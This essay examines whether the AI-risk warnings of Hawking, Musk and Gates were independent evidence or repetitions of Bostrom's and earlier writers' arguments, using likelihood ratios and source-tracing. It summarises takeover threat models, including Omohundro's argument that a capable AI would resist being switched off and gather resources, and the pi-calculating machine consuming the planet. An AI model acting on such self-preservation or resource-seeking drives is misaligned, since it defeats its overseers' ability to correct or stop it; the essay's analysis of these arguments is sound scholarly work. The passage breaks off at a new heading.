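# Celebrity AI Warnings: Independent Testimony or Repetition of Philosophers' Arguments?

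## The question, the people and the terms

On August 3, 2014 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended a book on Twitter. The book was *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Musk called it "worth reading" and went straight on to a warning: people needed to be "super careful with AI", which was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also printed a follow-up from the same day. In it Musk hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

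The physicist Stephen Hawking had already voiced a similar worry, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, voiced one early in 2015. Much of what the three men said had appeared earlier in the work of less famous writers, Bostrom above all. Readers of the tweet learned that a philosopher had written a book about a danger and that Elon Musk took the danger seriously, but the second fact may not be separate evidence from the first. Digital Trends began its story on the tweet by noting that Hawking had discussed the dangers of AI and that Musk apparently felt "the same way". How much their agreement adds to the opinion of one man depends on how each formed his view.

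### Who they were, and what the book was about

Bostrom, the specialist, was in 2014 a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large questions about humanity's future. According to the author's note on Amazon's page for *Superintelligence* (2014), he had some 200 publications and a background in philosophy, physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. He had worked for years on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.

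Musk had invested in DeepMind, before Google bought it, and in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had done this to keep an eye on the field rather than to earn a return, and that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome there". *Elon Musk*, IBTimes UK's report on the tweet, quotes the remark. Bostrom's book went on sale in Britain in July, so Musk's worry did not begin with the published book. It may still have come from a book, since Pasick notes that Musk also endorsed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, an earlier popular book on the same danger.

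Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, known among physicists for his work on black holes and to the public for *A Brief History of Time*. Gates had built Microsoft into the dominant software company of its day and by 2014 gave most of his time to his charitable foundation. Neither they nor Musk had made a career of AI research.

A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. He argues that people may one day build such a machine, that they would find it very hard to control, and that their future would then depend on what it did. The Oxford Martin School (2014), the research school at Oxford to which he belonged, announced his book *Superintelligence* with his comparison to animal species, many of which now depend for their survival more on humans than on themselves. In a passage that Pasick quotes, Bostrom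 calls it possible, and probably technically easier, to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than to build one that values human welfare. Such a machine might seek to use the whole planet for its calculations, even if it hated no one. Bostrom (2014) writes that humans do have one advantage, because they get "to make the first move" and can try to shape the machine's goals before it becomes powerful.

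### Two witnesses, or one witness and a friend

The vocabulary for weighing such agreement comes mostly from philosophy and the law of evidence, and a road accident is enough to introduce it.

A van and a bicycle collide at a crossroads, and an insurer wants to know whether the van ran a red light. Ana, who was waiting for a bus, says it did. Ben tells the insurer the same thing in two versions of the example. In the shop version, he was looking out of a shop window across the road. In the supper version, he was at home all day and heard the story from Ana over supper.

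Ana's statement is testimony, which is a person's statement used as evidence that its content is true. Philosophers disagree about what else testimony requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a definition by C. A. J. Coady that requires the speaker to have the competence, authority or credentials to speak truly on the matter. It also describes a looser definition by Elizabeth Fricker, which doesn't restrict the subject or the speaker's relation to it. Under Coady's definition, one would have to settle Musk's competence before calling his tweet testimony. Fricker's is more convenient because it leaves open how much a piece of testimony is worth, including the possibility that it may be worth nothing.

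An endorsement is a public statement that somebody else's claim or argument is right, or that people should take it seriously. A relay is an endorsement that passes on another person's claim without adding evidence for it. Ben's account in the supper version is a relay, even if he is honest, intelligent and completely sure of himself, because everything he knows about the accident came from Ana.

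The likelihood ratio measures how much weight a statement has as evidence. It is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that Ana, given her eyesight and where she stood, would report a red light 80 percent of the time if the van had run it and 20 percent of the time if it had not. Her report is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A report with a ratio of 1 has no weight, because it is equally probable either way.

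The likelihood ratio plugs into Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say the insurer knows the van driver's good record and starts out thinking that there is a 20 percent chance he ran the light. That is odds of 1 to 4. Ana's report multiplies the odds by 4:

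1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, a probability of 50 percent

In the shop version Ben's eyesight and position are as good as Ana's, so his report multiplies the odds by 4 again:

1 × 4 = 4, or 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent

In the supper version, Ben repeats whatever Ana told him. Once she had told him the van ran the light, he would say so whether or not it was true. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the insurer's estimate should stay at 50 percent.

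If the insurer had heard only from Ben in the supper version, Ben's report would have been worth a full 4, because it would have included Ana's observation. A relayed report is worthless only to someone who has already counted its source. Likewise, a person who had never heard of Bostrom could reasonably take some evidence from Musk's tweet, part of which would be Bostrom's judgment at second hand. That person would be mistaken to read Bostrom later and count him again in full.

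Ana's and Ben's reports are conditionally independent in the shop version but not in the supper version. Two opinions are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one gives us no information about the other. Even in the shop version, Ana's report should raise the insurer's estimate of the chance that Ben will report a red light from 32 percent to 50 percent, because it makes it likelier that the van ran the light, and Ben would probably have seen that. Once the insurer knows whether the van ran the light, her report has no further bearing on his. Agreement between good witnesses is therefore to be expected and is no sign of collusion.

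Conditional independence can also fail when nobody copies anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes two security cameras pointed at the same spot from a similar angle. If one camera picks up a passer-by who merely looks like the defendant, the other probably does too, so a court that treated the recordings as independent would overrate them. Two people who read the same persuasive book are in a similar position, even if they never speak to each other.

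The error can be large because the ratios for independent pieces of evidence are multiplied together. Another example in the same entry starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 that a defendant is guilty. Hair evidence with a ratio of 40 and a DNA match with a ratio of 200 raise those odds to 8 to 1. This calculation is valid only if hair colour and DNA profile are independent, as the example assumes. After a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, a prosecutor had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of several features of a couple, including the man's beard and his moustache, and reached a figure of 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict, partly because men with beards are fairly likely to have moustaches too.

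Courts often instruct forensic experts to state a likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to the people who must decide (Mortera and Dawid, 2008, *Probability and Evidence*). The same separation is useful for Musk's tweet. Readers differ enormously in how likely they thought the danger was beforehand, but they can still agree on how far the tweet should shift their odds.

### What an endorsement can do

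An endorsement like Musk's tweet can draw attention to the claim that AI is dangerous, provide evidence that the claim is true, and provide evidence that the argument for it deserves study. It may do one of these very well and another hardly at all.

Twitter users retweeted and favorited Musk's tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Newcomb (2014) wrote for ABC News, in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, that "when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, on whose board Bostrom sat, was pleased to report in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) that press coverage of the tweet had mentioned how few research centres worked on the problem, and had named Bostrom's institute and CSER. Musk's fame would have drawn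 much the same attention if he had been wrong, so the attention is little or no evidence that he was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

Publicity can also misrepresent an argument. IBTimes UK told its readers that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising", which is a poor description of a machine programmed to calculate more digits of pi. Still, some people who saw Musk's tweet will have gone on to read the book. If its argument persuaded them, Musk only directed them to it, and their reasons were Bostrom's.

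Musk's tweet is evidence that superintelligence is a serious danger only if he was more likely to send it if the danger is real than if it is not. The condition is stricter for a reader who already knows Bostrom's view: Musk must have been more likely to agree with Bostrom if Bostrom was right than if he was wrong. Musk's intelligence and knowledge matter only to the extent that they would have made him more likely to agree with a correct view than a mistaken one.

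It takes much less to show that an argument deserves study than to show that it is true. An engineer who thinks a bridge is probably safe still sends for an inspector if she sees a one in twenty chance that it isn't. When an argument concerns human survival, a modest chance that it is sound is reason enough to study it for a few evenings, and a capable person's word that it is not silly can supply that reason. The scientists quoted on the book's Amazon page differed in how far they endorsed its argument. Martin Rees, a past president of the Royal Society, wrote only that people inclined to dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction "may think again" after reading the book. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that Bostrom "makes a persuasive case" for the importance of AI's future impact. A reader can accept Rees's remark and still think Bostrom is mistaken. Musk both recommended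 the book and made a claim about the world in one tweet, calling the book "worth reading" and AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", which is still an opinion about the world despite the "potentially".

### The thesis and the rival view

The thesis under examination is that the endorsements of Hawking, Musk and Gates amplified an existing argument and were not independent evidence for its conclusion. If so, once a reader has taken into account that Bostrom and his predecessors made the argument, learning that these three men agree should multiply the odds of the conclusion by a number very close to 1. The thesis does not imply that the three men were insincere or that the danger is unreal.

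The rival view is that when capable readers check an argument, their endorsement adds some support to it. In the supper example, suppose that Ben walks to the crossroads the next morning before going to the insurer. He stands at the bus stop, makes sure that Ana could have seen the traffic light from there, and then says that he believes her. He saw nothing of the accident, but his agreement now counts for a little, because he would have said so if a tree had hidden the light. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosopher's study of how lay people can decide whom to trust, allows for this. A person's opinion can be partly independent of a source if it bypasses that source, as a separate eyewitness's does, or if the person hears the source's reasons, looks for objections that the source never considered, and agrees only after answering them.

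Both routes are possible for Musk. Newcomb reports that Musk commented after reading the book, so he had the chance to check it for flaws. His remarks to CNBC in June suggest that he may also have had independent knowledge through the companies he had invested in, though he illustrated the danger in that interview with the film *Terminator*, which is weak evidence of inside knowledge. Someone who already has a worry is also easily pleased by a book that shares it. The tweet gives no reasons, so nobody can tell from it whether Musk tested Bostrom's argument or merely liked it.

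The disagreement therefore depends on two facts about each man: where he got his opinion, and whether he would have noticed, and said so, if the argument had been bad.

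## Where Hawking, Musk and Gates got their warnings

### Hawking and his co-authors

Hawking went public before Musk and Gates did. In April 2014, he and three other scientists published an article in the Huffington Post, prompted by a new Hollywood film, *Transcendence*. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who also praised Bostrom's book, and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. On May 1, two months before Bostrom's book went on sale, the British newspaper *The Independent* ran a slightly different version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014).

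Hawking and colleagues start from physics, writing that no law of nature rules out an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain. Machines more intelligent than people could then repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credit to Irving John Good, a British statistician who published it in 1965. They take the word for the resulting upheaval, "singularity", from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In the short term, they say, the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complain that hardly anybody was doing serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, of which they name four: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity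 Institute.

The article doesn't name Bostrom, but he directed the Future of Humanity Institute and sat on CSER's board. Tegmark, one of the article's authors, had started FLI that winter with his wife and a few friends. On May 6 the University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) described Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of CSER's advisory board, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called them its advisors when it announced the article. Hawking was also a founding member of FLI's scientific advisory board, as Tegmark recalled in the Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam*, though he may have joined after the article came out, since FLI's founders did not celebrate its incorporation until May 23. Either way, three of the four authors were recommending an institute they advised. *The Independent* did not mention this in its author notes, which listed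 only their university posts, books and prizes.

The idea for the article with Hawking came from Tegmark's group. In *Life 3.0*, his book about the future of AI, Tegmark (2017) says that he and the other founders of FLI held brainstorming meetings at his house with students, professors and other local thinkers. They turned the top-rated ideas into projects, and the article was the first. This doesn't establish who wrote which sentence, and Hawking may have argued over every line. *The Independent* put only Hawking's name in its headline, while MIT News, listing the Huffington Post version, introduced it as an article co-authored by Tegmark.

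In 2017 Hawking supplied a blurb for Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The blurb, which appears on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's page for the book, opens by saying that all of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", should ask what we can do now to improve our chances. Hawking and Tegmark had both signed a Huffington Post article three years earlier that, as quoted by Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*, ends with almost the same sentence. Counting the article and the blurb as two warnings would therefore mean counting that line twice.

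Hawking gave his best-known warning on his own, in a BBC interview in December 2014. The interviewer asked about the new version of the system he used to speak, which Intel had developed with help from the British company Swiftkey and which contained a basic form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Although the question was about his own equipment, using software that helped him choose his next word would have taught him very little about machines that outsmart humanity. By then, he had also been advising CSER for at least seven months.

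In May 2015 Hawking spoke about the opportunities and challenges of AI at a Google conference outside London. *Hawking AI speech* (Tegmark, 2015) describes the talk as a brief history of intelligence. His fullest statement came that October in written answers to Reddit users, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted for FLI. Hawking wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but will flood an anthill if it is in the area. He also returned to Good's idea, writing that once an AI is better than people at designing AI, its intelligence may end up exceeding ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. He told readers to distrust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would come in their lifetime.

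One user asked why a machine would try to survive when evolution had never given it the urge. Hawking answered that an AI could in principle have any goals, but that "as emphasized by Steve Omohundro" a very intelligent one would probably try to survive and gather resources, because both would help it achieve its other goals. Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had published this argument in 2008. Hawking credited him again when answering a second question.

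The ant comparison may have a source too. In his article on Musk's tweet, Pasick quotes Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, who said that a superintelligence might ignore people's interests much as builders ignore ant colonies. Dewey later helped draw up a list of research priorities for FLI, the institute that Hawking advised. Borrowing is therefore possible, but no more than that, because ants are an obvious example of a creature that people kill without disliking it.

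Neither the 2014 article nor the Reddit answers mention Bostrom or *Superintelligence*. The Reddit user who asked about survival also asked which two books everyone should read, and Hawking's published reply names none. Khatchadourian (2015) wrote in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, that physicists such as Hawking had "echoed" the warning in *Superintelligence*. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Hawking's first warning came before the book. On the evidence of these statements, the common claim that all three men cited *Superintelligence* is wrong about Hawking.

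He credited Good, Vinge and Omohundro, and Bostrom's book draws on the same three, so his warning still isn't a new observation. Suppose Ana, the witness at the crossroads, had told her story to a second guest at supper. If that guest passed it on, he would be repeating Ana rather than Ben, but an insurer who had already counted Ana's account would learn nothing new from him.

### Musk before and after the tweet

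Musk's worry about AI predates his tweet of August 2014. The earliest date comes from *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which his lawyers filed in February 2024 when he sued OpenAI, the AI company he had helped found in 2015. According to the complaint, he met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at SpaceX's factory in California in or around 2012. They talked about the greatest threats facing society, and Hassabis stressed the dangers of AI. Musk says he became increasingly concerned after this conversation that a superintelligent machine might threaten humanity.

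Musk began to raise the subject with others, among them Larry Page of Google. By his account, he warned Page in 2013 that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that this would be the next stage of evolution, and called him a "specist" for favouring his own species. Late that year Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind, and he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy it first, but failed. After the sale Musk began to hold dinners to discuss how to counter Google and promote AI safety. He doesn't say who came, so it is unclear whether Bostrom's colleagues were among the guests.

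Musk had an interest in telling the story this way. His case against OpenAI was that he had paid for a charity to protect humanity and the founders had turned it into a business, and an old, sincere worry about AI would help that case. His account of the dates has also shifted. When the dispute came to trial in April 2026, he testified that his concerns had crystallised at a 2015 meeting where Page called him a "specieist" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The complaint places that insult in 2013. The two men may have had the same quarrel twice, and a worry can crystallise long after it begins. But Musk's worry began before 2015, because he had already expressed it in a recorded CNBC interview in June 2014.

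The source of Musk's worry is harder to establish. If he got it from Hassabis, he got it from someone building the technology, which would matter a good deal for the question of independence. But Hassabis had to get the idea from somewhere too, and people around DeepMind were already discussing it. Musk repeats a report that one investor, after meeting Hassabis, remarked that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot him. Musk also says that his concerns "mirrored" those of Hawking and of Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published a widely read essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, in 2000. That means only that their concerns were similar, so it is unclear whether Musk had read either man at the time. He does not mention Bostrom when he explains how his concern arose, perhaps because a judge was more likely to have heard of Hawking.

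Musk endorsed two books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Barrat argues, in Pasick's summary, that an AI will have a drive to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its purpose. Hawking credited the same idea to Omohundro. Musk's warning that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" may also be second-hand. He added it to a recommendation of *Superintelligence*, which Khatchadourian summarises as arguing that AI could be a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

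Musk had no formal tie to FLI when he sent the tweet, so he was not promoting an institute that he already advised. The tweet led Tegmark to get in touch, and the two spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board, attend its first conference, and perhaps fund a research programme.

That is not true of Musk's later remarks. In October 2014, at the end of an hour-long talk about space at MIT, a student asked him about AI. Musk said that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". He also said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, as Fortune (2023) quoted him. He was already an FLI adviser, and he first met Tegmark in person that day, just after leaving the stage. In January 2015 he told Reddit users that "the timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned", and called for much more work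 on AI safety, as TheBlaze (2015) reported. FLI announced the programme he was paying for that same month.

Musk's public statements are also hard to trace by their content. He used comparisons to a boot loader, nuclear weapons and a demon, which convey how worried he was but leave out the reasoning that led him there. Hawking's warnings are easier to trace because he gave premises, and a reader can look up who first published them.

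### Gates, Musk and the book

In a January 2015 interview with the online magazine Backchannel, Gates distinguished the threat of job losses over the next twenty or thirty years from that of a later "strong AI" that would control resources and have goals that conflicted with human ones. He did not want to stop or slow the research, but he placed himself closer to Musk and Bill Joy than to Google.

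A week later, on January 28, Gates answered questions on Reddit. One user introduced the term "machine superintelligence" by asking how much of an existential threat it would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed the question. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, but a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He added, "I agree with Elon Musk and some others on this". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) printed the reply the same day.

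Gates named Musk, then, and did not name Bostrom. The "others" could be Bostrom, Hawking, Joy or people he had met in private. Nor does agreeing with Musk mean that he had learned the idea from Musk. People often mention a famous name to show where they stand, as a voter might say that she is with the senator on taxes, having held the view for years. Gates had certainly thought about machine intelligence before. A chronology of his remarks by Emerj, a market research firm, lists ahead of the Reddit answer one in which he accepted that artificial intelligence was possible but expected it to take "at least five times as long as Ray Kurzweil says". (Kurzweil is an inventor known for early dates.)

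Two months later, on March 29, 2015, Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed Gates and Musk together at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China. Musk compared AI with nuclear research, where releasing the energy is easy and containing it safely is very hard, and said that people should put far more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. Gates said that he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

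The wording seems reliable, but the number of pages that repeat it is weak evidence of that. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice of the recommendation and 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), published on a technology blog, contain almost the same long sentence about Gates echoing Musk's concerns, so one must have copied the other or both copied a third source. A newspaper report in China Daily (2015) is a better check. It reported on the day itself that Gates had mentioned the book, and the rest of its account is so garbled in translation that it is unlikely to have been copied from a press release.

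Gates also gave reasons at Boao, which Musk rarely did, and 33rd Square quotes them at length. He said evolution has given humans a general-purpose learning algorithm, a way of turning experience into knowledge. It runs "in an extremely slow computer", he said, pointing at his head. That computer has little memory and can send data to others only by talking, and every new one starts from nothing and has to learn to walk. Nobody had yet reproduced the algorithm in software, he said, but once somebody did, it would run on far better hardware and could read everything on the internet. It would therefore pass the human level almost at once, perhaps before anyone noticed it had reached it. He asked of people who dismissed the problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

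Bostrom's book makes much the same comparison, listing speed, memory and ease of copying among the advantages a digital mind would have over a biological one. Gates may have been summarising what he had read, but he could also have known from his working life with computers that they are faster than neurons and easier to copy. He was probably drawing on both, though nobody can now tell how much he owed to each. His remarks do show that he could explain in his own words how quickly a machine might overtake people, which a bare recommendation would not show. He said little about why the machine would then be hard to control, which is what makes being overtaken frightening, beyond his January phrase about conflicting goals.

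We don't know when Gates read *Superintelligence*. If he had read it by January, his agreement with Musk and his later praise of the book both came from reading it. If he read it in February or March, he was already persuaded by then.

By March 2016, the headline of *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) described Gates as agreeing with both Musk and Hawking. In August 2026 he told *The New York Times* that AI posed a grave threat to jobs and human life and that dealing with the risks should be "the world's top priority", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He reached that opinion after seeing eleven more years of AI, so readers should weigh it separately and not use it to strengthen what he said in 2015.

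### Where the book's ideas came from

Bostrom might seem less central than his fame suggests if Hawking drew on older writers and Musk on a conversation from 2012. Bostrom was not the first to make these arguments. Khatchadourian writes that *Superintelligence* "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality" and that his contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic life. Four earlier publications contain most of what Hawking, Musk and Gates later repeated.

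Good's 1965 article supplied the idea of an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The first ultra-intelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Impett quotes this sentence in *Prometheus Wired* and adds that Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hawking and his co-authors also played on the word "last" in 2014, when they wrote that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last".

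Vinge quoted Good in a 1993 essay and wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called what would follow a singularity because people living beforehand could not foresee it. He made the prospect vivid but gave less explanation of why the machines would be hostile.

Omohundro's 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with any goal could be dangerous without being hostile. A chess-playing machine, for example, will play more chess if nobody switches it off and if it has more computing power. If it is sufficiently capable, it therefore has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more hardware, even though nobody programmed it to do either. Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the planet to calculate pi is the same argument with a different goal, and so is Hawking's ant analogy.

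Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a chapter on AI as a global risk in the same year. He warned readers not to imagine an AI as a kind of person with affections and grudges. Pasick quotes his line that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Bostrom co-edited the collection on global catastrophes in which the chapter appeared, so he knew it at least six years before his own book came out.

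In 1996, as a graduate student in London, Bostrom joined an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. Its members hoped that technology would abolish disease and even death, and they wanted superintelligence built because they thought it would make this possible. Khatchadourian describes the discussions as "nerdy, lunatic, imaginative, thought-provoking". Anders Sandberg, a former member, later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The argument in *Superintelligence* thus developed over about two decades among people who read each other's work.

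Bostrom's four predecessors cannot be counted as four more independent witnesses, since Vinge had read Good, and Bostrom had read all of them. But each contributed a step that the others had not, and some, like Bostrom himself, had at first looked forward to superintelligence, so there is less reason to suspect that they wanted to find it dangerous.

### Praise and money in the other direction

The book and the institutes gave the three men at least some of their arguments, and got publicity and money in return. After the Boao interview, the Future of Humanity Institute announced that Gates had "discussed FHI's research", an exaggeration, since he had recommended a book. CSER also reported the recommendation. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that FLI was honoured because Gates had called its new research programme "absolutely fantastic". Musk, who was on stage with Gates,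 was paying for that programme.

FLI had begun on a smaller budget. When Tegmark explained the plan to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER and one of the programmers who created Skype, Tallinn within an hour offered up to $100,000 a year. Musk gave $10 million, but he nearly decided against it. On December 27, 2014 he told Tegmark by phone that he didn't think it was going to work. He feared that a safety research programme might give people a false sense of security and let reckless researchers press ahead while only claiming to care about safety. Tegmark argued with him until the line went dead. Musk then emailed to offer $5 million over three years, and asked whether to make it $10 million.

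Tegmark's story is the best evidence that Musk could think critically about what these people told him. He raised a real objection, one that some critics of safety research still make. But his objection was to the remedy, and nothing in the story suggests he ever pressed Tegmark or Bostrom in the same way on whether the danger was real.

Musk announced the gift on January 4, 2015, at FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, just after taking part in a panel on superintelligence. The other panellists, who were still on stage, included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge, and Shane Legg, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Two of the four earlier writers were therefore on stage with Musk, who had made their subject famous. FLI later said that the conference had helped to launch the research programme.

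The gift shows that Musk was sincere, because people rarely spend $10 million on a worry they don't have. But after January 2015 his independence was harder to defend. He funded and advised one institute, and he shared platforms with the people whose argument he was endorsing. By 2017 they were praising one another's work. On CSER's page for *Life 3.0*, Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Tallinn and Martin Rees, another of CSER's founders, all commend Tegmark's book.

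### Who depended on whom

The table below sorts the links by how well the evidence supports them. "Documented" means the man himself, or someone who worked with him or interviewed him, has said he used the source. "Probable" means circumstantial evidence suggests he used it, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't show whether he did.

| Whose opinion | Possible source | Grounds | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
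| Hawking, 2014 | Good and Vinge | The article credits both | Documented |
| Hawking, 2014 | Tegmark and his circle | The article was FLI's first project; Hawking and Tegmark both advised CSER | Documented |
| Hawking, 2015 | Omohundro | Hawking credits him in two Reddit answers | Documented |
| Hawking, 2014–2015 | Bostrom's book | First warning older than the book; no mention in the article or the Reddit answers | Unknown |
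| Musk, from 2012 | Hassabis | Musk's own account, written for a lawsuit | Documented |
| Musk, before August 2014 | Hawking and Joy | Musk says only that his concerns "mirrored" theirs | Unknown |
| Musk, 2014 | Barrat's book | Musk endorsed it; date of reading not recorded | Probable |
| Musk, August 2014 | Bostrom's book | The tweet recommends it, and the nuclear comparison resembles the book's | Documented |
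| Gates, January 2015 | Musk | Gates says that he agrees with him, not that he learned from him | Probable |
| Gates, January 2015 | Bostrom's book | Gates mentions "some others" without naming them | Unknown |
| Gates, March 2015 | Bostrom's book | Gates recommends it and reasons along similar lines | Documented |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Good, Vinge, Omohundro and Yudkowsky | Shared ideas, an edited volume and two decades of discussion | Documented |
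| Hassabis, 2012 | Bostrom or his predecessors | Musk gives no source for Hassabis's concern | Unknown |

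## When agreement adds evidence and when it only repeats

Musk and Gates both recommended *Superintelligence*, and Hawking credited Good, Vinge and Omohundro. Their agreement could still count as evidence. A mathematician who checks a colleague's proof and finds it sound gives other people a reason to trust it, even though every idea in it came from the colleague, but one who praises the proof because she likes the colleague does not. Tracing an opinion to its source therefore doesn't show whether the person who holds it checked the argument.

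### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Goldman starts with a novice who must choose between rival experts but can't judge their arguments. Counting the experts on each side can mislead the novice, and Goldman gives two examples. In the first, a guru's followers adopt every opinion he holds. In the second, someone hears a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically from the same source. In both cases, the additional people don't make the claim more believable to a listener who knows where they got it.

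A record of being right, which might seem to separate experts from rumour-mongers, isn't enough to make someone's agreement count as further evidence. The guru's followers believe exactly what he believes, so they are right exactly as often as he is, yet their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. Goldman points out that a method for pooling opinions devised by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner goes wrong here, because it gives some weight to anybody who does better than chance. Under that method, a guru could strengthen his case simply by recruiting more followers.

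The proof takes a few lines. Let H be the claim, X the guru and Y a follower, and read the vertical bar as "given that". Somebody who learns only that X believes H should multiply the odds of H by this likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

Somebody who learns that X and Y both believe H should use this one instead:

P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false)

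The probability that X and Y both believe H equals the probability that X does, times the probability that Y does given that X does. Using that rule above and below the line splits the ratio into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

The left-hand factor is the ratio for X alone. The right-hand factor is Y's contribution, and it compares how likely Y is to agree with X when X is right and when X is wrong. A guru's blind follower is certain to agree either way, so the follower's factor is 1 divided by 1, and the ratio for the pair is the same as the ratio for the guru alone.

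This can happen even if Y doesn't copy X every time. He might follow X 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent. If the percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong, it cancels out of the ratio. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Suppose that Ben, who heard about the accident from Ana, is forgetful and passes her story on to the insurer only 40 percent of the time. With Ana's earlier figures of 80 and 20 percent, the probability that the insurer hears the story from both of them is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if it is true and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 if it is false. The ratio is 4, the same as for Ana's report alone.

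Disagreement is a sign of judgment only if it comes more often when the other person is mistaken. People often defend somebody's independence by pointing out that he doesn't always agree with the person he is supposed to be following, but that isn't enough, because Ben doesn't always repeat Ana either.

Y's agreement does add weight if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman allows two ways this can happen. Y may bypass X and see correctly what X misperceived, or he may test X's reasons against new objections before he agrees, so that he could have rejected the idea even though he got it from X. Suppose Ben, after checking the view from the bus stop, would back Ana 90 percent of the time if she was right and 60 percent if she was wrong. His agreement has a factor of 1.5, which raises their combined ratio from 4 to 6. An insurer who began at odds of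 1 to 4 would end at a probability of 60 percent rather than 50.

The listener needs some reason to think that Y took one of these routes. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may presume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people who work on the same subject have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. He thinks a presumption of partial independence may be justified for scientists, because we can expect them to criticise each other's work. That presumption rests on the habits of a profession, so it does not automatically extend to famous people who praise a book.

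### Followers who choose whom to follow

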